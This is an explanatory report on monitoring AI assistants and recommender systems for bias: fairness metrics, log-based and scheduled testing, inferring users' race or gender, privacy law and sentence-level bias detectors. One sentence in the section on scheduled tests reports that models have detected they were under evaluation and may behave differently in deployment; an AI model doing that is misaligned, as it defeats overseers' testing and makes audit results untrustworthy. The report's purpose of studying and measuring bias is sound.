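# Real-time bias assessment in AI assistants and recommender systems

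## What a live bias monitor does and what it can measure

A live bias monitor is software that runs beside a deployed AI system and scores its outputs for unequal treatment of groups of people, such as women and men or native and non-native speakers. The system may be an assistant like ChatGPT, which writes answers to requests, or a recommender, which picks and orders the videos, products, jobs or posts that a person sees. Operators have long monitored such systems for speed, crashes and accuracy, but fairness monitoring came later and is less complete. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that a 2017 checklist of 28 tests for production machine learning includes seven monitoring tests, none of which covers fairness, and that two free fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, assess a model only at a single point in time.

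"Bias monitoring" can mean finding biased text, measuring a disparity (a difference between groups in what the system gives them), or reducing that disparity for the people who get less. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. A filter may catch every slur while the assistant still gives non-native speakers worse answers, and measuring that disparity accurately does not reduce it.

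Finding biased text and measuring a disparity also need different evidence. A reader can point to a stereotype in a single response, but disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of group membership, shows only in a comparison between users. In an example from *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of ChatGPT, a user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which could stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. A user with a woman's name gets education projects, and one with a man's name gets engineering projects. A content filter would pass both answers, because neither contains an offensive word. One such pair doesn't show that the name matters, because ChatGPT's answers are partly random. If every user had an even chance of either kind of project, one woman-man pair in four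 would still match the stereotype, and another one in four would reverse it. Only a difference between those two rates, over many answers, is evidence that the name matters. The study found such a difference for one wording of the request, but it disappeared when the researchers asked for "some" projects instead of "5".

### How an answer or a ranking comes about

An assistant writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each request, the software around the language model combines the operator's standing instructions, anything the service has stored about the user, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends. Any part of that text can contain information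 about the user's identity. Eloundou and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. Dialect and passing remarks such as "I go to church" also carry information, as *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) notes.

A recommender typically cuts a large catalogue down to hundreds of candidates, uses a model to predict how likely the user is to click on, watch or buy each one, and sorts them by that prediction. Many services then reorder the list for variety or to satisfy some rule before the page loads. The ranking can differ by gender or race even if the system has no field for either, because viewing history correlates with both. The service logs what people click and uses those clicks to train the next version of the model.

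### Where a monitor can attach

A monitor can sit between the model and the screen and check text in real time, meaning before the user reads it or within moments of that. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes both options for Bedrock Guardrails. In synchronous mode, the software holds back each chunk of text until it has been scanned, which delays the answer. In asynchronous mode, the software shows each chunk immediately and scans it in the background, so a user may read offending text before the software blocks it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the same tradeoff for its own guardrails and recommends the faster setting only for low-risk uses.

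Software in the response path handles one answer to one user at a time. It can flag a slur or a stereotype, but it cannot compute a difference between groups unless another component keeps a tally across answers. The check also has to be light, because it delays the response. The method in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) uses a judge model (a language model prompted to rate another model's output) only offline, and runs a lighter mechanism during generation. In a recommender, the equivalent check runs after items are scored and before the page loads, when software can still reorder the list. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, reserve the word "monitor" for software that observes and estimates, and use "enforcer" for software that overwrites outputs to keep a fairness measure within a target range. A guardrail that blocks text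 also intervenes, but it enforces a content rule rather than a range for a fairness measure.

A monitor can instead work from the log of past traffic. SageMaker Clarify, an AWS service for conventional prediction models, does this. In the example in AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, the software collects two days of predictions and computes the gap between two groups in the share of favourable predictions. It then puts a confidence interval around the gap and raises an alert if the whole interval lies outside an allowed range, such as −0.1 to 0.1. AWS's *Schedule Bias Drift Monitoring Jobs* shows an hourly schedule. Tan, Donini, Kenthapadi and colleagues, in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe Amazon's monitoring service as detecting bias drift "in real-time". Since "real-time" can therefore include a delay of two days, a buyer should ask the vendor how long the delay is.

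Updating a bias estimate takes almost no time. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that update their estimate after every event, and each update took less than a millisecond. The delay comes from waiting for enough people from each group to appear, and for the outcomes of the decisions about them.

A monitor that reports an average since launch can be slow to show a change, even if it updates instantly. Cano and colleagues prove that after *t* decisions, one more decision can move such an average by at most 1/*t*. Suppose a system has made 100,000 decisions with no gap between groups, and an update then opens a gap of 10 percentage points. After 10,000 more decisions, the average since launch shows a gap of about 0.9 points. A two-day window would show a gap close to 10 points, but the figure would be noisier. Designers therefore have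 to choose whether to measure fairness since launch or current fairness, and for an alarm, current fairness is usually the right choice.

The remaining option is the scheduled test. The operator keeps a set of requests, runs them against the live system every night or at every release, and compares the results. Eloundou and colleagues ran a test of this kind by taking the first messages of stored chats and generating new answers to each under different user names (counterfactual replay). "Real time" here means as recent as the last run. The operator can hold the request fixed and vary only the apparent user, which ordinary traffic never allows. The weakness is that test results may not reflect actual use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, mentions cases in which models detected that they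 were under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in deployment.

Anyone starting now will probably have to assemble a log-based monitor from parts. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers keep it. AWS's *Clarify availability change* correctly describes the bias metrics as standard arithmetic on label counts, which customers can reproduce in their own code, but other parts of building a monitor are harder. For language models in production, the same page points customers to monitoring that scores safety, relevance, fluency, adherence to guidelines, and coherence. Each of these scores describes a single response, so none of them compares groups of users.

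### Unequal treatment and unequal results

Disparate treatment occurs when an assistant gives Javiera a simpler answer than Javier to the same question because of her name. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face produces worse results for one group. For example, speech recognition software applies the same procedure to every voice but works less well for people with non-native accents. A test that changes only the user's name can reveal the unequal answers but not the accent problem, because it holds the way people speak constant.

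The distinction also matters in US law, which changed in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule on 22 April that removes disparate impact from the regulation on equal access to credit, effective 21 July, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders against dropping disparate-impact analysis altogether, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. An operator who measures only disparate treatment may therefore satisfy the amended credit rule and still break a state law. Two civil-rights and community groups sued over the credit rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer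 (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Most older research on bias concerns people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants, defendants and job candidates. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to these people third-person fairness, and fairness to the person using the assistant first-person fairness. They argue that first-person fairness deserves more attention, since people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

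Abeliuk and colleagues classify tasks by whether they are first-person or third-person and whether they involve prediction or generation. Résumé screening is third-person prediction, a reference letter is third-person generation, career advice is first-person generation, and personalised ranking is first-person prediction. They point out that a model could pass every third-person benchmark and still give less useful medical advice to users whose names or style signal low status. Their scheme treats recommenders as affecting the user, which suits films but is less suitable for a site that shows job candidates to recruiters, because the candidates also have a stake in the ranking. A monitor that measures only outcomes for recruiters will miss the effects on candidates.

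### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Two formulas recur throughout the field. Both apply to yes-or-no decisions. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for a favourable decision, $Y=1$ for a person who in fact merits it, and $A$ for the person's group. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Equalized odds requires the same rate among those who merit the decision, and also among those who do not:

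$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Take a recommender that decides whether to show users an advertisement for an engineering job, with these invented counts:

| | Qualified, shown | Qualified, not shown | Unqualified, shown | Unqualified, not shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Group B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

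Suppose groups A and B each contain 50 qualified and 50 unqualified people. The system shows an advertisement to 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people in group A, and to 25 of each in group B. Half of each group sees the advertisement, so demographic parity holds exactly, and a monitor that tracks only the overall rate would report a gap of zero. But equalized odds fails for both qualified people, who see the advertisement at rates of 80% in group A and 50% in group B, and unqualified people, whose rates are 20% and 50%. In group B, the system does no better than chance at distinguishing qualified from unqualified people.

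It is tempting to track both and demand zero on each. That works only if the groups have the same share of qualified people, or if the system is useless. Let $q$ be that share, $t$ the rate at which qualified people see the advertisement and $f$ the rate for unqualified people. The overall rate is then $tq + f(1-q)$. If equalized odds holds, $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, and the overall rates differ by

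$$(t - f)(q_a - q_b)$$

With $t$ = 80%, $f$ = 20% and shares of 50% and 30%, the difference is 12 percentage points. It is zero only when the shares are equal or when $t = f$, which means the decision is unrelated to merit. The monitor's builder has to decide beforehand which of the two gaps should trigger the alarm.

Neither demographic parity nor equalized odds fits an ordinary chat. Eloundou and colleagues note that notions such as statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, apply only where the system makes a classification decision, and writing an essay or a recipe is not one. Refusals are the main exception because an assistant either helps or declines, so an operator can compare refusal rates between groups. Even then, someone must judge which requests deserved a refusal before the operator can measure equalized odds.

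### What to measure, and when the data arrive

| Measure | Data it needs | When they arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or stereotyped content in one response | The response, and often the request | As the text appears |
| Difference in answer quality between users | Many answers, a quality rating for each, and each user's real or simulated group | Within hours for a test with simulated users; days or more for real traffic |
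| Unequal exposure of the people or items ranked | The lists as displayed, with positions, and the group of each person or item | With every page view, though a stable figure takes many |
| Unequal error rates | Decisions, groups, and what turned out to be true | After the outcome: minutes for a click, months or years for a loan |

Scoring content is the easiest of these to run live because it needs only the text. *LLM BiasScope* (2026) presents a typical tool, in which one classifier marks biased sentences in the prompt and the response, and another sorts them by type of bias. The tool also compares several models side by side, which helps in choosing a model, but it does not measure how any one model treats different users.

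Quality is harder to measure, mainly because it has no single scale. Abeliuk and colleagues group the possible measures into five categories: richness of language, stance (how much the answer hedges or asserts), coverage of the necessary content, whether the stated facts change with the user, and any number the answer recommends, such as a salary to ask for. A salary figure is the easiest to compare because it doesn't require a judge. With several metrics in each category, something will differ by chance, so they advise choosing the measures before looking at results.

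Exposure is the attention an item or person gets in a ranking, which researchers usually estimate from position. Measuring it requires no outcomes or ratings, so a recommender's operator can start on launch day if group labels exist.

Calculating error rates requires correct labels. AWS lets customers set time offsets because these labels may come late, and Rao and colleagues cite research that found them "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) therefore separates supervised monitoring, which compares predictions with known outcomes, from unsupervised monitoring, which doesn't need labelled data. Data protection law may also prevent the collection of labels showing which group a person belongs to, and every row of the table except the one on content depends on those labels.

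### Why measure after launch

A test before release describes the system, its users and the world as they were on the day of the test, and all three change. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. In the first, if non-native speakers get poor service from a voice assistant and stop using it, the company collects less of their speech. The next version then trains on a less balanced sample, and service gets worse for the non-native speakers who stayed. In the second, a bank lends at equal rates to eligible people in two groups. If defaults are more common in the poorer group, its average credit score falls and the gap between the groups widens, even though the policy appeared fair. Both are feedback loops, in which the system's outputs alter its later inputs. The paper's evidence for them is modest, since the voice-assistant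 example is a hypothetical scenario and the lending result comes from a simulation.

Changing the model can also change the size of the disparity and even its direction. Abeliuk and colleagues sent GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5 identical requests for employment advice under Chilean names that signal high or low status. GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to the high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations, while Qwen-2.5 wrote more positively to the low-status names, by 0.37. A company that replaced one model with the other would reverse the bias in its product, and an audit done before the switch would not show the change.

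A system's bias can change even when the system does not. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines a machine-learning system that values property for taxation. Its valuations stay fixed between updates while some kinds of property gain value faster than others, so the tax burden falls out of proportion to property values, in a direction that relative price movements predict. The system reduced inequality in only one of three deployments. This evidence comes from real deployments, but of a tax system rather than an assistant or recommender. The paper also notes that the European Union's rules on post-market monitoring require continuous data collection but don't specify what should trigger a review. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) recommends regularly recalculating measures such as demographic parity and equalized odds on recent data, which would at least set a time for review.

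None of these methods can detect a disparity that nobody thought to measure. The monitors that Henzinger and colleagues describe in the 2023 paper track one numerical feature across two groups, and they assume that the monitor can observe each person's group, the decision and the person's reaction. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". They also warned of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where the data happen to be, which in this field favours scores for offensive text. They raised Goodhart's law too, which holds that once people work to improve a number, it stops reflecting what they cared about. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which swaps names, misses differences in how groups write and what they ask about. An assistant could show no disparity on the name test and still give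 worse help to people who write in dialect.

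## Finding out which group a user belongs to

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each, and most services have no record of this. LinkedIn invites its US members to state their race and ethnicity, and about 6% have done so, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. US lenders need this information for fair-lending analysis, but those outside the mortgage business are generally not allowed to collect it, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. An operator without this information can ask users for it, infer it from other data, or test the system with invented users.

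### Asking people

A person's own answer is usually the best label available for race, religion or gender identity, but people who answer differ from those who don't. In a LinkedIn analysis, about 35% of White survey respondents held senior roles, while Osoba and colleagues put the figure at 23% for White members in the wider US membership. LinkedIn tried to correct for this self-selection statistically. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but the company could not reliably establish their size and would have had to redo the correction for every AI system it tested.

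The privacy cost is a stored record that ties sensitive answers to accounts, although the people in it chose to be there.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

Names are easier to get than survey answers, at least where people sign up under their real names. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) gives the racial make-up of 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames, based on voter files from six Southern US states. Assistants have names to work with much less often, and ChatGPT had one in only about 15% of chats. Many names are also common in several groups, so a name alone is often weak evidence of a user's group.

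Adding an address helps. The standard US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts from the racial make-up of a surname in census data and adjusts it for where the person lives. For each group $k$, let $n_k$ be the share of the surname's bearers who belong to it, and $a_k$ the share of its members nationwide who live in the person's area. The probability that the person belongs to group 1, say, is that group's product of the two shares, divided by the sum of the products for all groups:

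$$\frac{n_1 a_1}{n_1 a_1 + n_2 a_2 + \dots}$$

Take an invented surname whose bearers are 70% White, 25% Black and 5% Hispanic. Suppose the person's postcode area is home to 1 in every 100,000 White Americans, 8 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 100,000 Hispanic Americans. Then

$$P(\text{Black}) = \frac{0.25 \times 8}{0.70 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 8 + 0.05 \times 2} = \frac{2.0}{2.8} \approx 71\%$$

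On the surname alone, the best guess was White. The address changes it to Black, with a 29% chance of being wrong.

The formula's assumption that surname and location are unrelated within a racial group is not quite true. Relatives live near each other, and *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) notes that Indian and Chinese Americans, whom the census places in one group, have different surnames and live in different places. The census data also have gaps. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

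Published accuracy figures can make BISG look better than it is for this purpose. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups. Concordance is the chance that a random member of a group gets a higher probability for that group than a random non-member does, so it measures how well the method sorts people, and a method can sort well and still attach many wrong labels. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, labelled 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, using a version of BISG that also takes first names. They gave each voter the most probable label. Overall, 81% of the labels were right, but their counts work out very differently by group:

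| Self-reported group | Voters | Share labelled correctly | Share labelled White |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |

Nearly a third of Black voters were misclassified as White. The method also intrudes on privacy, because the operator needs a full name and address and assigns a race, sometimes the wrong one, to people who never disclosed theirs.

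### Inferring a group from the conversation

Some users tell an assistant which group they belong to, for example by mentioning that they are pregnant or seventy. Labels based on these statements are fairly reliable but cover only users who had a reason to share the information.

A language model can often guess a user's group even when the user never states it. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) removed every explicit self-disclosure from users' chat histories and had a model infer age bracket, gender and country. Results were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed group members. The model reached 0.51 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country, against 0.23, 0.52 and 0.26 for always guessing the most common answer. In the median history, the first 5% of messages, the smallest portion tested, were enough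 to identify gender. The model needed more messages to identify women than men (37% of the history on average, against 21%), so a monitor that labels people early in their history would probably make more mistakes about women.

Anyone who writes enough therefore gets a label, so coverage is high. But the model partly relied on stereotypes, which is a serious defect in a bias monitor. Suppose it labels users who ask about childcare as women, and the assistant gives simpler answers to questions about childcare. The monitor will report a gender gap even if the assistant gives men and women the same answer to the same question. The assistant may also be making the same guesses. *DAIQ* (2025) audits whether models attribute gender or race to users based on questions that contain no demographic cues.

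This method intrudes on privacy more than any other here, because the operator has to analyse private conversations to infer something the user left out. The result also shows that removing self-disclosures doesn't anonymise a log.

### Inventing users

With synthetic users, the operator assigns the identity, so the label is known to be correct and no real person's privacy is at risk. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), for example, an invented user might say she is an Asian woman and later ask how to introduce herself in an email signature, a question whose answer may depend on who she is. A score for how well the model's responses matched the stated race stayed near 100 through six rounds of conversation in one case, but fell from 93.5 to 41.4 in another. A test that states the identity only once, at the start, may therefore measure less of its effect as the conversation goes on.

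Synthetic users can show how a system reacts to an identity, but not what real users with that identity received. To measure that, an operator needs real traffic and has to accept errors in the group labels.

### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Even the harmless kind of labelling error, which is unrelated to the outcome, can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. For example, if an assistant resolves 70% of requests from group A and 60% from group B, the true gap is 10 points. If 80% of the people given each label belong to that group and the other 20% belong to the other group, the measured rate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68% for people labelled A and 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62% for people labelled B, so the measured gap is only 6 points.

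In general, if $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the shares of correct labels among people labelled A and B,

$$\text{measured gap} = (p_a + p_b - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

An operator who knows the two shares can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the factor in brackets, but the margin of error grows in the same proportion. Xin and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of groups, in which each group's measured effect is a weighted mixture of the true effects of everyone who carries that group's label.

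Errors that are related to the outcome are worse, because they can push the estimate in either direction. A US regulator relied on BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and later studies found that BISG tended to overstate disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why. In its simplest example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. A proxy that labels everyone by the majority in their neighbourhood puts all the approved people in A and all the rejected people in B, so the gap appears to be 100 points. The people it mislabels are the approved members of B and the rejected members of A, whose results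 would have narrowed the gap.

One remedy is to count each person towards every group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it, rather than assigning them a single label. A resident of the rich neighbourhood then counts 0.7 towards A and 0.3 towards B. In this example, weighting gives the true gap of 40 points. It works here because people in the same neighbourhood get the same result whatever their group. If members of A also do better than their neighbours from B, weighting averages out that difference and understates the gap. When Chen and colleagues studied about 17 million US mortgage applications with location as the only proxy, single labels overstated racial gaps in approval and weighting understated them.

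BISG-based estimates can greatly understate disparities. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) checked estimates against self-reported race in North Carolina's voter file. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular BISG-based estimate was 24.1, and the paper's own method gave 48.5. That method assumes that surname has no bearing on the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. This is plausible for party registration but a bad assumption for an assistant that can see the user's name, since the name's effect on its responses may be the bias the operator wants to find.

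Both kinds of error appear in the insurance data that Xin and colleagues matched to their voters. With self-reported race, Black voters faced car-insurance premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Randomly mixing the labels would have reduced that gap to $1.71, but the estimate with inferred labels was $3.42, probably because the method is more likely to label people Black in heavily Black postcodes, where premiums are also higher. For Hispanic voters, inferred labels slightly lowered the estimate, from $3.55 to $3.32. An operator therefore can't assume that a proxy-based figure understates the disparity. The most useful safeguard is to compare the two estimates for the outcome in question on a sample of users with self-reported labels, although the people who volunteer for such samples may not be representative.

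### LinkedIn's method, and the price of privacy

LinkedIn runs the best-documented system of this kind. The company introduced the method in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), and Osoba and colleagues describe the version now in production. It splits the work between a responsible-AI team, which handles the race data, and the product team whose system is under test:

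1. The responsible-AI team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, so that no single answer is certain to be true.
2. It computes BISG probabilities from surname and postcode area, combines them with the survey answers, and lowers the most confident values so that survey respondents don't stand out.
3. Both teams encrypt the member identifiers, each with its own key. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so they can match records without reading each other's lists. They then delete the identifiers.
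4. The product team encrypts its measurements, such as the quality of the ranking each member saw, in a form that still allows addition. The responsible-AI team weights these encrypted values by the race probabilities and adds them up without being able to read them.
5. The product team decrypts the group averages and nothing else. The teams delete all member-level data after each run.

All this happens in batches, so the monitor can't follow a disparity minute by minute.

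The encryption barely reduces precision. On synthetic data with known answers, the encrypted computation was accurate to within 0.0003. But it makes testing much more laborious, requiring at least ten times as much effort as testing a comparable system run by a single team.

Added noise reduces precision. LinkedIn's technique, randomised response, keeps a true answer among six categories with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+5)$ and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five at random. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. LinkedIn uses 4.5, which keeps 94.7% of answers. Osoba and colleagues concede that this is weak protection by itself. With six groups of equal size, a 10-point gap in the survey data would appear as 9.4 points. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a much stronger guarantee, it would appear as 2.2. Unlike BISG's errors, this noise has a known rate and is unrelated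 to the outcome, so the operator can correct for it. At $\varepsilon = 1$, however, the correction makes the margin of error about four and a half times as wide.

Aggregation, or releasing only totals for groups above a minimum size, requires fewer resources. But someone who sees totals for two groups that differ by one member can subtract them to learn that member's value, so LinkedIn also restricts which measurements its teams may run. Other companies combine the techniques differently. Airbnb has an outside organisation do the computation, and Meta, which also uses surname and postcode, adds noise to the totals.

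In published tests, LinkedIn found no statistically significant racial disparity in a system that ranks members or in one that recommends items to them, but the tests could have missed a real disparity. The method uses the same weighted average that understated the registration gap in North Carolina by more than half, and Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that vague BISG probabilities pull measured disparities towards zero. Their confidence intervals also don't account for errors in the BISG estimates. The method reports a disparity only when the groups' intervals don't overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant. The results do make a very large disparity unlikely among the members tested, who exclude everyone outside the US and, because of local privacy laws, residents of some states.

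### Why small and intersecting groups suffer most

Even when a proxy has the same error rate for every group, its labels are less reliable for smaller groups. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of users, and the proxy correctly labels 80% of the members of each group. Among 1,000 users, it labels 260 as B, of whom 80 belong to B and 180 don't. Only 31% of the people labelled B are therefore in the group, and by the formula above, a true gap of 10 points between the groups would be measured as 2.8 points.

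Noise added for privacy has the same effect. If 1,000 of 100,000 survey answers come from one small group, then at LinkedIn's setting about 947 of the 1,000 keep their true label, while about 1,040 of the other 99,000 get that label by chance. More than half of the records with that label are then mislabeled, even though the noise changed only one answer in twenty.

Proxies are often least accurate for these groups. A study cited in *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* found that datasets covering 24 US states and Puerto Rico misclassified over 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* left out its results for that group and for multiracial people because BISG estimates them poorly. This avoids reporting unreliable results, but readers can't learn how these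 groups fared.

Merging groups is the usual alternative. To test its ranking of members, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one category and everyone else into another. The test compares adjacent members in a ranking, so with six groups it would have needed enough examples of fifteen pairings. The merged test is more sensitive to a disparity that all three groups share, but if the system ranked Black members too low and Hispanic members too high, the two errors could cancel out.

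Labeling errors compound when a group is defined by more than one attribute. If race labels are right 80% of the time and gender labels 90%, and the mistakes are independent, both labels are right for only 72% of people. A group such as Asian women is also smaller than the group of all Asian people or all women. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) notes that the number of possible groupings is unlimited. An operator therefore has to choose a few, and should publish which ones it left out.

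### European law on sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Gender and age are not on the list, so an operator can measure gaps between men and women under the ordinary GDPR rules. To measure gaps between ethnic groups, it needs an exception such as Article 9(2)(g), which covers processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest.

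The EU's AI Act originally served as such a law only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Few assistants or entertainment recommenders qualified. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) declares bias detection and correction a substantial public interest and extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

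The Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* allows operators to process sensitive data for bias correction only when strictly necessary. For systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The operator must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict and document access, prevent other parties from accessing the data, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data as soon as it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The National Law Review reported that European data protection authorities asked for the contested strict-necessity test in January 2026, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the final agreement reinstated it.

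Under these conditions, a permanent ethnicity column in the user database would be hard to defend. A system like LinkedIn's, which deletes its labels after each run, fits them much better. The ban on access by other parties may rule out giving raw labels to an outside auditor. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias, and the rest of the GDPR still applies. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR itself was still before the EU's legislators on 1 July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

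Even developers who are allowed to use group labels may have no way to get them. BISG depends on US census tables, and Osoba and colleagues doubt that it will transfer to Europe soon, because European countries lack a shared set of ethnic categories and collect different data.

### Whether to collect the data at all

The argument against collecting group labels is that a dataset built to detect discrimination can also be used to discriminate. Someone may re-identify individuals from supposedly aggregate results, or a later manager may find another use for the labels. Osoba and colleagues, who built such a system, accept that these harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is supposed to protect, and that the risk grows with the amount of data and how long the company keeps it. Inferring the labels raises a further objection, because a user who declined to state their ethnicity has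 arguably already refused to let the company know it.

A disparity doesn't go away when nobody measures it. In Scotland, poor ethnicity records in the health service hid a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers, according to research cited in *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*. This made it hard for health officials to respond to the risk.

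The reply is convincing only if the labels are good enough to reveal the disparity and someone will act on the result. If a company infers everyone's ethnicity, finds that its margin of error is wider than any plausible gap, and files the report, it has taken the privacy risk for nothing. It should first use the expected label errors and group sizes to calculate the smallest gap it could detect. If that is 15 points and a gap of 5 would matter, the company should recruit more survey volunteers or test with synthetic users before inferring anything about its real users.

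## Scoring and correcting a single response

A monitor that only scores a response for biased content needs no group labels and can act within seconds, sometimes before the user has read the response.

### From sentences to a decision

*LLM BiasScope* describes a tool that runs two classifiers on one sentence at a time. The first estimates the probability that the sentence is biased. If that exceeds 0.5, the second identifies the type of bias, such as a stereotype or an unfair generalisation about a group. The tool then charts the share of biased sentences, the average score and a count of each type beside the response. It also scores the user's prompt, which helps to show whether a stereotype came from the user or the model.

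The tool stops there, because its purpose is to compare models. A monitor in a live service must then pass the response, flag it for later review, rewrite it or block it. The right choice depends on how often the detector is wrong, since blocking a good answer by mistake deprives the user of it, while flagging it wastes a reviewer's time. Rewriting and blocking also require the software to hold back text until the check ends.

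That makes delay important. In the developers' tests, scoring took 0.14 seconds for one six-word sentence and 6.35 seconds for twenty short sentences, about a third of a second each. The developers suggest processing sentences in batches to speed this up.

Scoring sentences one at a time also loses context. "They usually struggle with this" is harmless if "they" are beginners but a stereotype if "they" are women. The tool can't detect bias by omission either. The developers acknowledge that a model that refuses sensitive questions may appear less biased than one that answers them. In their demonstration, two models each answered three questions three times. For a question about the causes of poverty, the tool marked an average of 28% of one model's sentences as biased and none of the other's. Those figures don't show whether the first model endorsed or merely described stereotypes about poor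 people, or whether the second gave a useful answer.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Researchers usually summarise a detector's accuracy as F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are biased, and recall is the share of biased items that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

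The tool's developers tested three detectors on 1,000 news sentences, of which 559 were biased. The one they chose had a precision of 92.4% and a recall of 80.1%, for an F1 of 85.8%. A classifier for toxic language flagged every sentence, so its recall was 100% and its precision was 55.9%, the share of biased sentences in the test. Its F1 was still 71.7%. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test items were biased.

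The candidates' rankings also change with the test. CrowS-Pairs is a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The toxicity classifier gave the more stereotyped sentence the higher score in 69% of pairs. Three other candidates, including the detector that the developers later chose, did so in between 38% and 57% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Beyond these two tests, the developers checked their detector on only 24 hand-picked sentences, which is weak evidence of how it handles an assistant's answers.

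### Word lists, classifiers, guard models and judge models

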